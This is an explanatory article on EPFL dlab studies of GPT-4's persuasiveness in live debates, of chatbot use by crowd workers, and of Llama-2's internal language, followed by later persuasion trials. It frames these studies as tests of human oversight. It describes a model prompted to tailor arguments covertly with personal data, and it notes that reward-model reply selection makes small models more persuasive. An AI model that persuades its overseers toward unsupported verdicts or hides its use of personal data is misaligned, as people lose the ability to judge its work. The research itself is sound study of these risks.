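# EPFL's data science lab on persuasive language models, chatbot use in human data, and the internal language of multilingual models

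## The laboratory, crowd work and learning from human feedback

The Data Science and AI Lab, or dlab, is a computer science research group at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Since 2023 its members have published work on three questions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT:

- Can a language model out-argue a person? In debates where one side was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 beat human debaters more often than not if it had personal data about its opponent, as Francesco Salvi and three co-authors found in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025).
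- Do humans still write the text that researchers buy as human? Often not unaided: Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that a language model had helped to produce 33–46% of the 46 summaries they bought online.
- In what language does a multilingual model work internally? Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023, passes through a stage that lies closer to English than to other languages, even when neither the prompt nor the answer is in English, as Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Llamas Work in English?*

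### The lab

Robert West, who heads the group, came to EPFL after a doctorate at Stanford. According to his EPFL profile, his research combines artificial intelligence, language processing and computational social science. The lab started in computational social science, which studies social behaviour through large digital records, such as what people click on, write or buy. A speaker's page from the 2017 Applied Machine Learning Days, AMLD's *Robert West*, lists the group under its older name, the Data Science Lab. Its subjects then included social networks, data mining and "human computation", the study of how to assign people the parts of a task that computers do badly.

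The *Publications* list on West's site shows how his research shifted. In 2021 he and his students wrote about who reads Wikipedia, how polarized online news reading is, what people eat on a university campus, and what happens to a hostile Reddit community after it moves to another site. From 2023 on, more of the papers are about language models, and those from 2026 include *From Model Training to Model Raising* and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. On its home page, EPFL dlab now describes its focus as "building AI that is safe for humanity" and lists the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving among its backers, along with Swiss and European public funding. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the lab describes its work in 2026 as AI safety and alignment (the effort to make a model's goals and values match what people want from it).

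Six other people worked on the studies described below, and most have since left Lausanne. Manoel Horta Ribeiro completed his doctorate with West in 2024, co-wrote the debate study and the crowd-work studies, and is now an assistant professor at Princeton. Salvi, first author of the debate study, did his master's degree in the lab and then became Horta Ribeiro's doctoral student. Veniamin Veselovsky worked with West on crowd workers and on the internal workings of Llama-2, then also began a doctorate at Princeton. Chris Wendler was a postdoctoral researcher in the lab and now works for the company World Labs. Giovanni Monea shared first authorship of the Llama-2 paper with Wendler, Veselovsky and West. Clément Dumas joined the lab as a research intern and was first author of the sequel, *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2025).

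### Crowd work

A crowd worker does small tasks for pay on an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. The buyer, whom Mechanical Turk calls a requester, uploads a task with instructions and a price, and a worker completes it by typing or clicking answers in a web form. Requesters at universities and companies pay for image labels, transcripts of recordings, summaries, survey answers and participation in experiments.

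Crowd work usually pays by the piece. In the 2023 study, Veselovsky and colleagues paid workers one dollar to condense the abstract of a medical paper from some 400 words to about 100. They conservatively estimated that a summary would take four minutes, which makes 15 dollars an hour, but the form also accepts a summary finished in one minute, which earns at a rate of 60 dollars an hour. Piece rates have always rewarded haste, and researchers doubted the quality of crowd work and were auditing Mechanical Turk data well before 2020. Since late 2022, however, workers have been able to use chatbots to produce good work quickly.

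Machine learning needed this labour because models learn from large numbers of examples, and people had to label them. By 2010 researchers were using Mechanical Turk for transcription and image labelling, and the large image collections that computer vision came to rely on grew out of the same kind of work. Psychologists and political scientists also used it to recruit participants without bringing them into a laboratory. Mechanical Turk acquired the nickname "artificial artificial intelligence" because software seemed to the requester to be doing tasks that people were doing. The title of the 2023 paper adds another "artificial" for the case in which the person hands the task back to software without telling the requester.

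West's group had itself hired crowd workers for research. In 2019 Horta Ribeiro, Kristina Gligorić and West ran an experiment on Mechanical Turk modelled on the children's game of telephone. Workers summarized medical abstracts, and other workers summarized those summaries, through eight successively shorter versions, so that the researchers could see which facts disappeared or became distorted. The experiment is only worth running with people. If a chatbot writes the summaries, the results describe how a chatbot loses information, which researchers could learn for less money by prompting it directly. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore chose the same task four years later, when they looked for language model use among crowd workers.

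### Training on human choices

Companies that build language models also pay people for their judgement, for a purpose that did not exist when Mechanical Turk opened. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This makes it fluent, but it may continue a question with another question, or with a rambling or rude answer. The usual remedy is feedback training, which in its simplest form has four steps.

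1. The model produces two answers to the same request, say an explanation for a ten-year-old of why the sky is blue.
2. A person reads both and marks the better one. Many thousands of such choices make up the preference data.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these records. It takes in a request and an answer and gives out a number, and training adjusts it until the answers that people chose score higher than the answers they passed over. It can then score answers that no person has seen.
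4. The language model produces fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable.

Developers can then collect new choices on the improved model and repeat the process. With human judges, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Step 4 needs far more judgments than anyone could pay people to make, so the reward model supplies them instead. People choose between two answers instead of grading each one because comparison is easier to do consistently. Two judges might give the same answer different scores, such as seven and five out of ten, but may still agree on which of two answers is better.

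The language model therefore learns from a reward model that imitates the judges. If the judges prefer answers that are long, confident or flattering, the reward model will tend to pick up that preference and training will pass it on to the language model. The training data also doesn't show how a judge made a choice, so a worker who pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice leaves the same kind of record as a worker who has read them. The published version of the lab's second crowd-work study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), warns that model use may be especially harmful where the buyer wants the diversity of human preferences, behaviours or opinions, as buyers of preference data do. Veselovsky and colleagues also mention a lack of diversity in the output as a known problem of models that have gone through RLHF.

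It is unclear how far the lab's crowd-work numbers apply to preference data. Some of the judges in feedback training are crowd workers, but developers also hire contractors and specialists, collect clicks from ordinary users, and openly use other models for part of the judging. Veselovsky and colleagues also measured a writing task. They speculated that any writing task whose instructions fit into a prompt might be affected in the same way, but said they didn't know how far the finding would generalize. Choosing between two answers takes no writing, so the incentive to hand it to a chatbot may be weaker.

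Researchers also use human judgement as a standard for testing models. In some tests, people rate a model's answers or say which of two models they prefer. In others, people label a set of texts, and researchers treat those labels as the "gold standard" and count how often the model's labels match. By mid-2023 several teams had reported that language models labelled data better than crowd workers, and in one case better than experts. Others had models fill in surveys in place of human respondents and obtained similar results. Sceptics wanted such claims checked against real people, and crowd-work platforms were the cheapest place to recruit them. If the workers there use models as well, the check compares a model with a model, and agreement is to be expected. Veselovsky and colleagues gave this problem as their reason for doing the study.

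### Inside a language model

Understanding the third question, about the language in which a model works, requires some idea of what happens between prompt and answer. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000 in Llama-2. The model looks up each token of the prompt in a table and replaces it with a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. These vectors then pass through a series of layers, 32 in the smallest model and 80 in the largest.

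Each layer computes an update for every vector and adds it on. Wendler and colleagues write this as

$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

where $h_i^{(j)}$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ after layer $j$, and $f_j$ is the computation that layer $j$ performs. The brackets after $f_j$ hold the vectors for that token and for all the tokens before it, and none for the tokens after it. In this way context gets in. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every sentence, and the layers can push it in one direction after "river" and in another after "savings". The vector for a given token at a given layer is a hidden state (Wendler and colleagues call it a "latent").

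In the readout, which follows the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to get one score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. It then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, so that they add up to one. For the last token of the prompt, these are the probabilities of what comes next. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the whole stack again for the next token. A chatbot needs several hundred of these runs to write a 300-word answer.

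A model normally applies its readout only to the last layer. But hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can also apply the readout halfway up and see which word ranks highest. Wendler and colleagues examined Llama-2 this way, which gave them evidence about the model's workings that doesn't depend on what the model writes. When a person asks a chatbot how it arrived at an answer, or what language it "thinks" in, the chatbot generates its reply token by token, like all its other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reply describes the hidden states correctly.

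### What connects the three questions

Oversight here means people checking, judging and correcting what a model does. Judges do this when they mark the better of two answers, testers when they rate a finished model, and engineers when they look for the cause of a bad answer. Oversight depends on three assumptions. The first is that the judges are human, or at least that the people relying on them know when they aren't. The second is that the model's arguments don't persuade judges to reach verdicts the facts don't support. The third is that when the output alone can't settle a question, people can check the model's inner workings without relying on the model's own description of them. The crowd-work studies test the first assumption, the debate study is relevant to the second, and the Llama-2 work tries one way of examining a model's inner workings.

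This connection is a retrospective interpretation, and the lab has not announced it as a programme. The papers share authors, especially West, but each has its own stated motive. Salvi and his co-authors wanted to assess how persuasive models could be misused. Veselovsky and colleagues worried about the validity of research data. Wendler and colleagues wanted to find the origins of linguistic bias and better understand how the models function.

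The lab advertises a different alignment programme. In a notice for a postdoctoral post starting in 2026, EPFL describes an agenda of "raising" models, which means working on a model's values from the first token of its training. It dismisses the usual approach of training a model first and aligning it afterwards as "lipstick-on-a-pig alignment". Developers ordinarily use feedback training for that later alignment.

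## A randomized trial of GPT-4 against people in live debates

Francesco Salvi, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West worked with Riccardo Gallotti of the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento on the first of the lab's three questions, whether a language model can out-argue a person. In most earlier studies, people read a text by a model or a human and then reported their opinion. The four researchers wanted to test a model in conversation, since that is how people use chatbots. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they had 900 people in the United States debate either another person or GPT-4, and recorded their opinions before and after. Their paper, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025, and they corrected one of its results in September 2026.

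The model was gpt-4-0613, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that newer models surpassed long ago. The figures apply to this early chatbot model, given a short prompt and no special training in persuasion.

### How a debate ran

Participants signed up through Prolific. They had to be adults living in the United States and could take part only once. They earned $3.15 for a session with a median length of 16 minutes, or about $11.80 an hour.

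1. The participant fills in a survey with six items: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.
2. Every five minutes, the software takes everyone who has finished the survey and draws a condition, an opponent, a topic and a side (for or against) at random.
3. Before learning which side to defend, the participant has one minute to rate the proposition from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") and to report how much they had thought about it before.
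4. Both sides write an opening argument, in four minutes.
5. Both write a rebuttal, in three minutes.
6. Both write a conclusion, again in three minutes, in which they can answer the rebuttal or repeat their first points.
7. In an exit survey, the participant rates the proposition again and guesses whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Only then do they learn the truth.

The researchers told participants that their goal was to persuade, and that they shouldn't try to find out whether they were facing a machine.

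The researchers collected 60 debate propositions that anyone could argue either way without looking things up. They excluded topics such as whether the US Senate should keep the filibuster (too technical) and whether human activity is the main cause of climate change (arguing it takes data), according to the study's preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024). Sixty US residents on Mechanical Turk then rated how much they agreed with each proposition, how much they knew about it and how debatable it was. The researchers dropped the ten propositions on which raters were most unanimous, then the twenty rated least debatable. They sorted the remaining 30 by opinion strength, the average distance of the raters' answers from the neutral midpoint, and divided them into low, medium and high groups of ten each.

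GPT-4 received a new prompt at each stage with the topic, its side and what the opponent had just written. The researchers limited it to one or two sentences per stage and told it not to address the opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. In the personalized condition, they added the participant's six survey answers, with political orientation marked as important. They told the model to "astutely use this information to craft arguments" likely to convince this person, and never to mention the traits or reveal that it knew them. Human opponents in the personalized condition saw the same six answers.

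### Twelve conditions and 750 data points

The trial varied whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent had access to the participant's survey answers, and whether the topic was in the low, medium or high strength group. This 2 × 2 × 3 design has twelve conditions. Each condition had 50 debates, five per topic, for a total of 600. There were 900 participants, 600 in the 300 debates between two people and 300 in the 300 debates against GPT-4.

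The main analysis includes 750 of the 900 participants. In the 150 plain human–human debates, both participants faced a human who knew nothing about them, so each debate supplies two data points, 300 in total. In the 150 personalized human–human debates, only one person faced an informed opponent, so the researchers used only that person's answers, which adds 150. The two GPT-4 conditions add 150 each. Two people who debate each other influence each other's answers, so the researchers adjusted the margins of error for pairs from the same debate.

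### From ratings to odds

The outcome is how much the participant agrees with the opponent's side after the debate. This is the participant's rating if they argued against the proposition, and 6 minus their rating if they argued for it. If someone who has to defend school uniforms lowers their rating from 4 to 3, their agreement with the opponent's side rises from 2 to 3, and they count as partly persuaded.

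Ratings like these have an order, but the steps between them needn't be equal. Going from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may take more, or less, than going from "disagree" to "neutral". The researchers therefore avoided averages in the main analysis and used a partial proportional odds model. It splits the scale at four cut points: above 1 or not, above 2 or not, and so on. At each cut it estimates the odds of ending above it, that is, the probability of ending above divided by the probability of ending at or below. Apart from the arrangement of the signs, the model in the preprint is

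$$\log \frac{P(\tilde{A}^{post} > a)}{P(\tilde{A}^{post} \le a)} = \alpha_a + \gamma_a \cdot \tilde{A}^{pre} + \beta_T, \qquad a = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

where $\tilde{A}^{pre}$ and $\tilde{A}^{post}$ are the participant's agreement with the opponent's side before and after the debate, $a$ is the cut point and $\beta_T$ is the effect of the condition. The term $\alpha_a$ sets the baseline at each cut, and $\gamma_a$ lets the starting opinion matter more at some cuts than at others. The effect of the condition is the same at all four. For the reference condition, a debate with an uninformed human, $\beta_T$ is zero. For the others, $e^{\beta_T}$ is the odds ratio.

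For GPT-4 with personal data, the odds ratio was 1.812, which the article reports as an 81.2% increase in the odds of greater agreement. The relative increase in probability is smaller. If 30% of people who debate a human end up above a given level of agreement, their odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of 0.78, or a probability of 44%.

The article's other headline figure, 64.4%, is the same result in another form. Take one participant who debated personalized GPT-4 and one who debated an uninformed human, both with the same starting opinion. If they end with the same score, discard the pair. Among the remaining pairs, the odds that the participant who faced GPT-4 was the more persuaded one are 1.812 to 1, so the probability is

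$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} = \frac{1.812}{2.812} \approx 0.644$$

The figure would be 50% if the opponent made no difference. The conversion is exact when there are only two possible outcomes, persuaded or not, and approximate on a five-point scale. It also excludes every pair that ended with the same score, and there must be many of those because only five scores are possible.

News reports often misreported this result. Gizmodo's *AI Gets a Lot Better at Debating* called GPT-4 "64.4% more persuasive" than human opponents, which confuses how often one side did better with how much better it did. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* correctly gave the 64% as a frequency but didn't mention the ties. Dolan (2025) made the strongest version of the claim in a headline, *Scientists demonstrate that “AI’s superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality”*. The claim that GPT-4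 beat humans needs at least the qualification that it had personal data about the people it debated.

### Results by opponent

The table compares each condition with the plain human–human debates. The 95% interval is the range of effects compatible with the data, and *P* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the opponent had no effect. The researchers set the significance threshold at 0.05.

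| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement | 95% interval | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | < 0.01 |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |

Only the result in the first row is statistically significant. The article describes plain GPT-4 as "on par" with human opponents, which is a stronger claim than the data support. The confidence interval for plain GPT-4 ranges from somewhat worse than a person to much better, so the trial neither found a difference nor ruled one out.

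The first two rows don't show that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. Testing that takes a direct comparison, which the published article got wrong. It reported *P* = 0.04 for personalized against plain GPT-4 and concluded that personalization made a real difference. In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis and got an increase in odds of 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and *P* = 0.07. They now write that the comparison can't establish conclusively that personalization adds anything to GPT-4's persuasiveness, which they attribute to the small number of debates per condition. They hadn't calculated in advance how many participants such comparisons would need.

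The correction matters because personalization was the study's most widely noticed finding. GPT-4 with personal data still did better than humans without it. Some of that advantage may come from the data and some from GPT-4's general ability to argue, and the trial can't separate the two with any confidence. It would also be wrong to conclude that personalization does nothing, because the 48.7% estimate is large and its interval only just includes zero. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since studied almost 77,000 participants to learn what makes models persuasive.

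After the correction, Salvi and colleagues still claimed that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than humans did, which seems too strong. Access to this information multiplied GPT-4's odds by about 1.49 and the human debaters' odds by about 0.84. The difference is in the direction they describe, but neither figure differs significantly from 1.

The preprint's figures differ slightly from the journal article's and still circulate. EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion*, for example, gives the preprint's increase of 81.7%. The preprint appeared in March 2024 and used data up to February, when the team had run only 110 of the 150 personalized human–human debates, so it has 820 participants instead of 900. Its estimates are +81.7% for personalized GPT-4, +21.3% for plain GPT-4 and −17.4% for informed humans. It also has the erroneous *P* = 0.04. The extra 40 debates changed the results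 little. The journal article also replaced "Large Language Models" in the title with "GPT-4".

### How far opinions moved

Odds ratios compare conditions but don't show how far anyone moved, so the researchers also ran an ordinary linear regression, which treats the steps of the scale as equal. Personalized GPT-4 shifted participants 0.36 points further towards the opponent's side than plain human–human debates did, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.60, on a scale that spans four points.

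Most of that difference comes from the plain human–human debates. In the preprint, Salvi and colleagues report that participants in these debates moved an average of 0.22 points *away* from their opponent's position and towards the side they had been told to defend, while participants who faced personalized GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards their opponent's. In the other two conditions, participants also moved away from their opponent's position on average. Participants wrote out their own arguments before reading the opponent's, and the researchers suspect that many of them persuaded themselves. So part of what personalized GPT-4 achieved was to offset an effect that the debate format probably produces. An average movement of 0.14 points is also too small to suggest that GPT-4 typically talked people out of their convictions, although a few people may have changed their views a lot while many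 didn't move.

When the researchers analysed the three topic groups separately, personalized GPT-4 had a significant advantage on topics where opinions were of low or medium strength, but not where they were strong (+64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to +216.1%, *P* = 0.14). This is weak evidence that strong opinions are harder to change, because 64.2% isn't much below the overall figure and each of these analyses uses only a third of the data. In the analysis the team originally planned, which leaves out the personalized human–human debates, the effect was significant in all three groups. Still, the claim in the article's discussion that GPT-4 outperformed humans "across every topic and demographic" is too strong.

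Salvi and colleagues also found that the topic groups, which they had taken from the Mechanical Turk raters, correlated very poorly with how strongly the debaters themselves felt. The preprint lists abortion and the death penalty as low-strength topics and school uniforms as a high-strength one. Individual starting opinions were a better predictor than the groups of whether somebody would change their answer in either direction. People who began with a moderate opinion were more likely to change than people who began neutral, and those with strong opinions were about as likely to change as the neutral ones. Participants also changed their answers less on topics that the raters knew more about.

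The preprint reports that Republicans had 60% higher odds than Democrats of greater agreement with their opponent, whoever the opponent was (*P* = 0.02). This was the only significant result among 25 demographic categories, and that many tests would produce about one by chance.

### What GPT-4 wrote

To look for an explanation, the researchers analyzed the text of the debates with LIWC-22, which counts words in psychological and linguistic categories, and the Flesch Reading Ease score, which rates a text by the length of its sentences and words. GPT-4's arguments had more markers of logical and analytical thinking and were harder to read than people's. People wrote more and used "I" and "you" more often. In further analyses, they found that GPT-4 relied heavily on facts and reasoning, while people told stories, appealed to what they had in common with the opponent, and expressed support and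 trust.

Some of these differences come from GPT-4's instructions. It wrote less because the researchers had limited it to a sentence or two, and it rarely used "you" because they had told it not to address the opponent. The researchers suggest that a different prompt could make it argue more like a person, and perhaps more persuasively.

None of this explains what personalization did, since GPT-4's style was much the same with personal data as without it. The researchers guess that the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised. For example, it could argue for a basic income by stressing economic freedom to one reader and poverty to another. If both arguments were equally analytical, a count of word categories would hardly show the difference. The researchers call the mechanism a "very open question", and since the correction it is also less certain that personalization changed how persuasive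 GPT-4 was.

### Recognizing the machine

In about three out of four debates with GPT-4, participants correctly said afterwards that they had faced an AI. When the opponent was human, only 52.0% of the 450 participants in that analysis recognized this, which is no better than chance. Participants who noticed GPT-4's style were therefore detecting a real difference, but they also mistook people for AI so often that suspicion alone was weak evidence. Easy-to-read text tended to make participants think the opponent was human.

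Participants who believed they had debated an AI also had 37.4% higher odds of greater agreement with their opponent (interval +3.0% to +83.3%, *P* = 0.03). One might expect the opposite if people discounted arguments they thought came from a machine.

But the researchers randomly assigned only the opponents, not people's beliefs about them, so the link may run either way. People may find it easier to concede a point when they don't think they are losing to a human. Or an unusually good argument may have changed their minds and convinced them that only a machine could have written it. Participants gave their guess after the debate, when either could already have happened. When the researchers repeated the main analysis controlling for these beliefs, the advantage of personalized GPT-4 fell only slightly, to 70.2%, and remained significant. The beliefs are therefore unlikely to account for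 the whole effect, but controlling for them can't fully settle the matter because the debate may have influenced them. A cleaner test would tell a random half of the participants at the start whom they were facing, and the researchers propose a study along these lines.

### Objections to the comparison

The human opponents may have been less persuasive than they could have been, because the software assigned sides at random. Many had to defend a view they didn't hold, which may have made their arguments half-hearted, whereas GPT-4 can argue either side on request. To check this, the researchers first added the human opponent's prior opinion to the statistical model and found that it had no significant effect on how persuasive the opponent was (*P* = 0.22). They then restricted the data to opponents who happened to be arguing for what they already believed. Personalized GPT-4 still came out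 ahead by 122.8%, with an interval from 6.2% to 367.3%. The second check is more direct, but the interval is so wide that it supports little beyond the direction of the effect. Neither check addresses the fact that some participants already agreed with the side their opponent was defending. A trial that paired people who actually disagreed would be closer to the arguments that matter in politics, but this was hard to arrange because people were paired in real time.

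The time limits also put people at a disadvantage. Three minutes is little time for a person to read an argument, think of an answer and type it, but ample time for a model to write two sentences. The limits probably hurt informed humans most, because they also had to study a profile and got no extra time to do so. Their result of −15.7% is therefore weak evidence about how well people can tailor an argument when they have time to prepare.

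The debaters were also ordinary Prolific workers, paid for completing a debate. The researchers did not include competitive debaters, campaigners or anyone else who persuades for a living, and suggest that future studies should. The trial therefore compares GPT-4 with arguments that paid strangers typed in ten minutes, which is a reasonable standard for much of what people read online but a low one for professional persuasion. Participants knew they were in an experiment, had no history with their opponent and followed a fixed sequence of turns. For these reasons, the researchers call the study a proof of concept and leave open how persuasive such a model would be on a social network.

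Some of the human opponents may have used chatbots themselves. The researchers told participants that using one would exclude them, a kind of instruction the lab tested in its own crowd-work research. They still discarded 20 debates in which at least one person showed clear signs of chatbot use or plagiarism, such as an impossible typing speed or ChatGPT's familiar style. They discarded another 13 for empty, nonsensical or incomplete answers, and recruited new participants to replace all 33. The 20 make up about 3% of all debates, but a manual check finds only careless use. Undetected chatbot use by human opponents would have made the human condition more like the GPT-4 condition, and so would probably have reduced the measured difference.

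The departure from the registered plan looks less worrying. Before collecting data, the team registered a 3 × 3 design with three types of opponent (human, GPT-4 and personalized GPT-4) and three topic groups. They would add personalized human debates on some topics if resources allowed. They ultimately ran these debates on all topics, with the same number of debates as the other conditions, and described the design as 2 × 2 × 3. They also report the originally planned analysis, and its results agree with the main ones.

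Two features of the outcome limit what the trial can show about oversight. The researchers deliberately chose propositions that people can debate without evidence, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. These have no agreed correct answer, so a participant who moves towards GPT-4 has not necessarily made a mistake. A person judging a model's work needs to resist bad arguments while accepting good ones, but the trial measured only whether participants' ratings moved. Participants also gave their second rating in the exit survey, a few minutes after the first. It records what they were willing to report right after a debate, and some of the change may have faded by the next day.

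## Later persuasion trials with newer models and stronger human opponents

Newer trials strongly support the claim that language models are more persuasive than people, at least in typed conversations between strangers. The evidence that personalization is the reason is weaker, and the most precise estimate of its effect is under half a point on a 100-point scale. Both claims circulated after the GPT-4 debate trial, which established neither, because GPT-4 had a clear advantage only with personal data and the trial couldn't isolate what the data contributed.

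### Persuaders paid for success

Human debaters in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* earned the same fee whether or not they persuaded anyone. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders according to their results. Salvi, who led the earlier debate trial, is one of the paper's forty authors. The team recruited 1,242 people on Prolific and randomly assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to take a quiz. Each quiz had ten two-choice questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Quiz takers worked alone, chatted with a human persuader, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic.

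For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its advice might not help them. The researchers banned chatbots and web searches, following recommendations from the EPFL lab's research on crowd work.

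Because the questions have right answers, this design can show whether persuasion leaves people better or worse informed, which the debates could not.

| Quiz taker's partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

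Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude improved their accuracy more than human persuaders did when arguing for right answers, and reduced it about twice as much when arguing for wrong ones. Its lead in persuading people was larger for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5), partly because most people got the answer right without help, which left less room for improvement.

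In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found that the model was significantly more persuasive than people only when it argued for wrong answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders of its own, so they used those from the first experiment for comparison.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points at the first question to about 4 at the tenth. Quiz takers became less likely to follow Claude when it argued for wrong answers, but their compliance barely changed when it argued for right ones. Those who stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed it less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. These analyses are exploratory, but they suggest that people can learn to distrust a model when they know enough to catch some of its errors.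 They would have fewer chances to do so when judging work beyond their knowledge.

However, paying people does not make them good at persuasion. The human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70, so Claude was still competing against ordinary online workers.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test, led by Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They talked either to a person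 or to one of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers didn't tell them which. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political. The table gives each group's effect relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Effect on ratings, in points | Models' lead over them, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
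| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for every conversation. The canvassers had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations and earned £140 an hour. This answers two objections to the GPT-4 trial, in which unprepared people had a few minutes to defend a side that the software had randomly assigned them. None of the 275 laypeople and debaters did better than the models' average.

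The researchers then invited 43 debaters back and let them train against the models that had beaten them. A coaching tool showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what a model would have written at any point. After training, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. They still trailed the models by 4.1 points.

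When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6. Without those limits, the models had produced 294 words in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The models' advantage apparently came from delivering far more arguments than a champion debater, not from writing better ones word for word. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and restricted ones about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

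That correlation doesn't prove that the claims persuaded people, since the restriction changed length, speed and content together. But it suggests a reason why GPT-4 without personal data had no clear advantage in the EPFL trial. The researchers limited it to one or two sentences per stage, which left little room for the claims that seem to have helped the model beat the debaters.

The interface also favoured the models somewhat. To keep chatbot text out of the human conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would be faster. So the finding applies to people who type every message live to a stranger.

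Reviews that pool many studies report smaller differences between AI and human persuaders. Huang and Wang, in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, combined 121 experiments and found AI about as persuasive as people, but their review includes communicators such as virtual assistants and robot journalists. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* covers only language models and found an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations across eight studies, which is practically zero. A later version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), covers seven studies with 17,422 participants and found weak evidence in one test that small studies were skewing the results. It attributes much of the disagreement between studies to context, so an average near zero is compatible with a large advantage in some settings. Both reviews of language models came out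 before the trials with debaters and canvassers.

### What makes a model persuasive

Comparing models with people doesn't show which features of a model matter for persuasion. The main source on that question is the earlier and larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which had no human persuaders. In it, 76,977 British adults held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations with 19 models about 707 political positions. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions, and measured the effect on a 0–100 scale against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

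| Change to the model | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in initial training | +1.59 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| Reward model chooses each reply, open models | +2.32 |
| Reward model chooses each reply, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Prompt asks for facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 |
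| Personalization | +0.43 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI hasn't said what it changed.

The researchers trained this study's reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion, rather than which reply a judge would like. At each turn, the language model wrote at least twelve candidate replies, and the software sent the one the reward model scored highest. This made a small Llama model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Someone without a frontier model, or unwilling to respect a developer's safeguards, could do the same.

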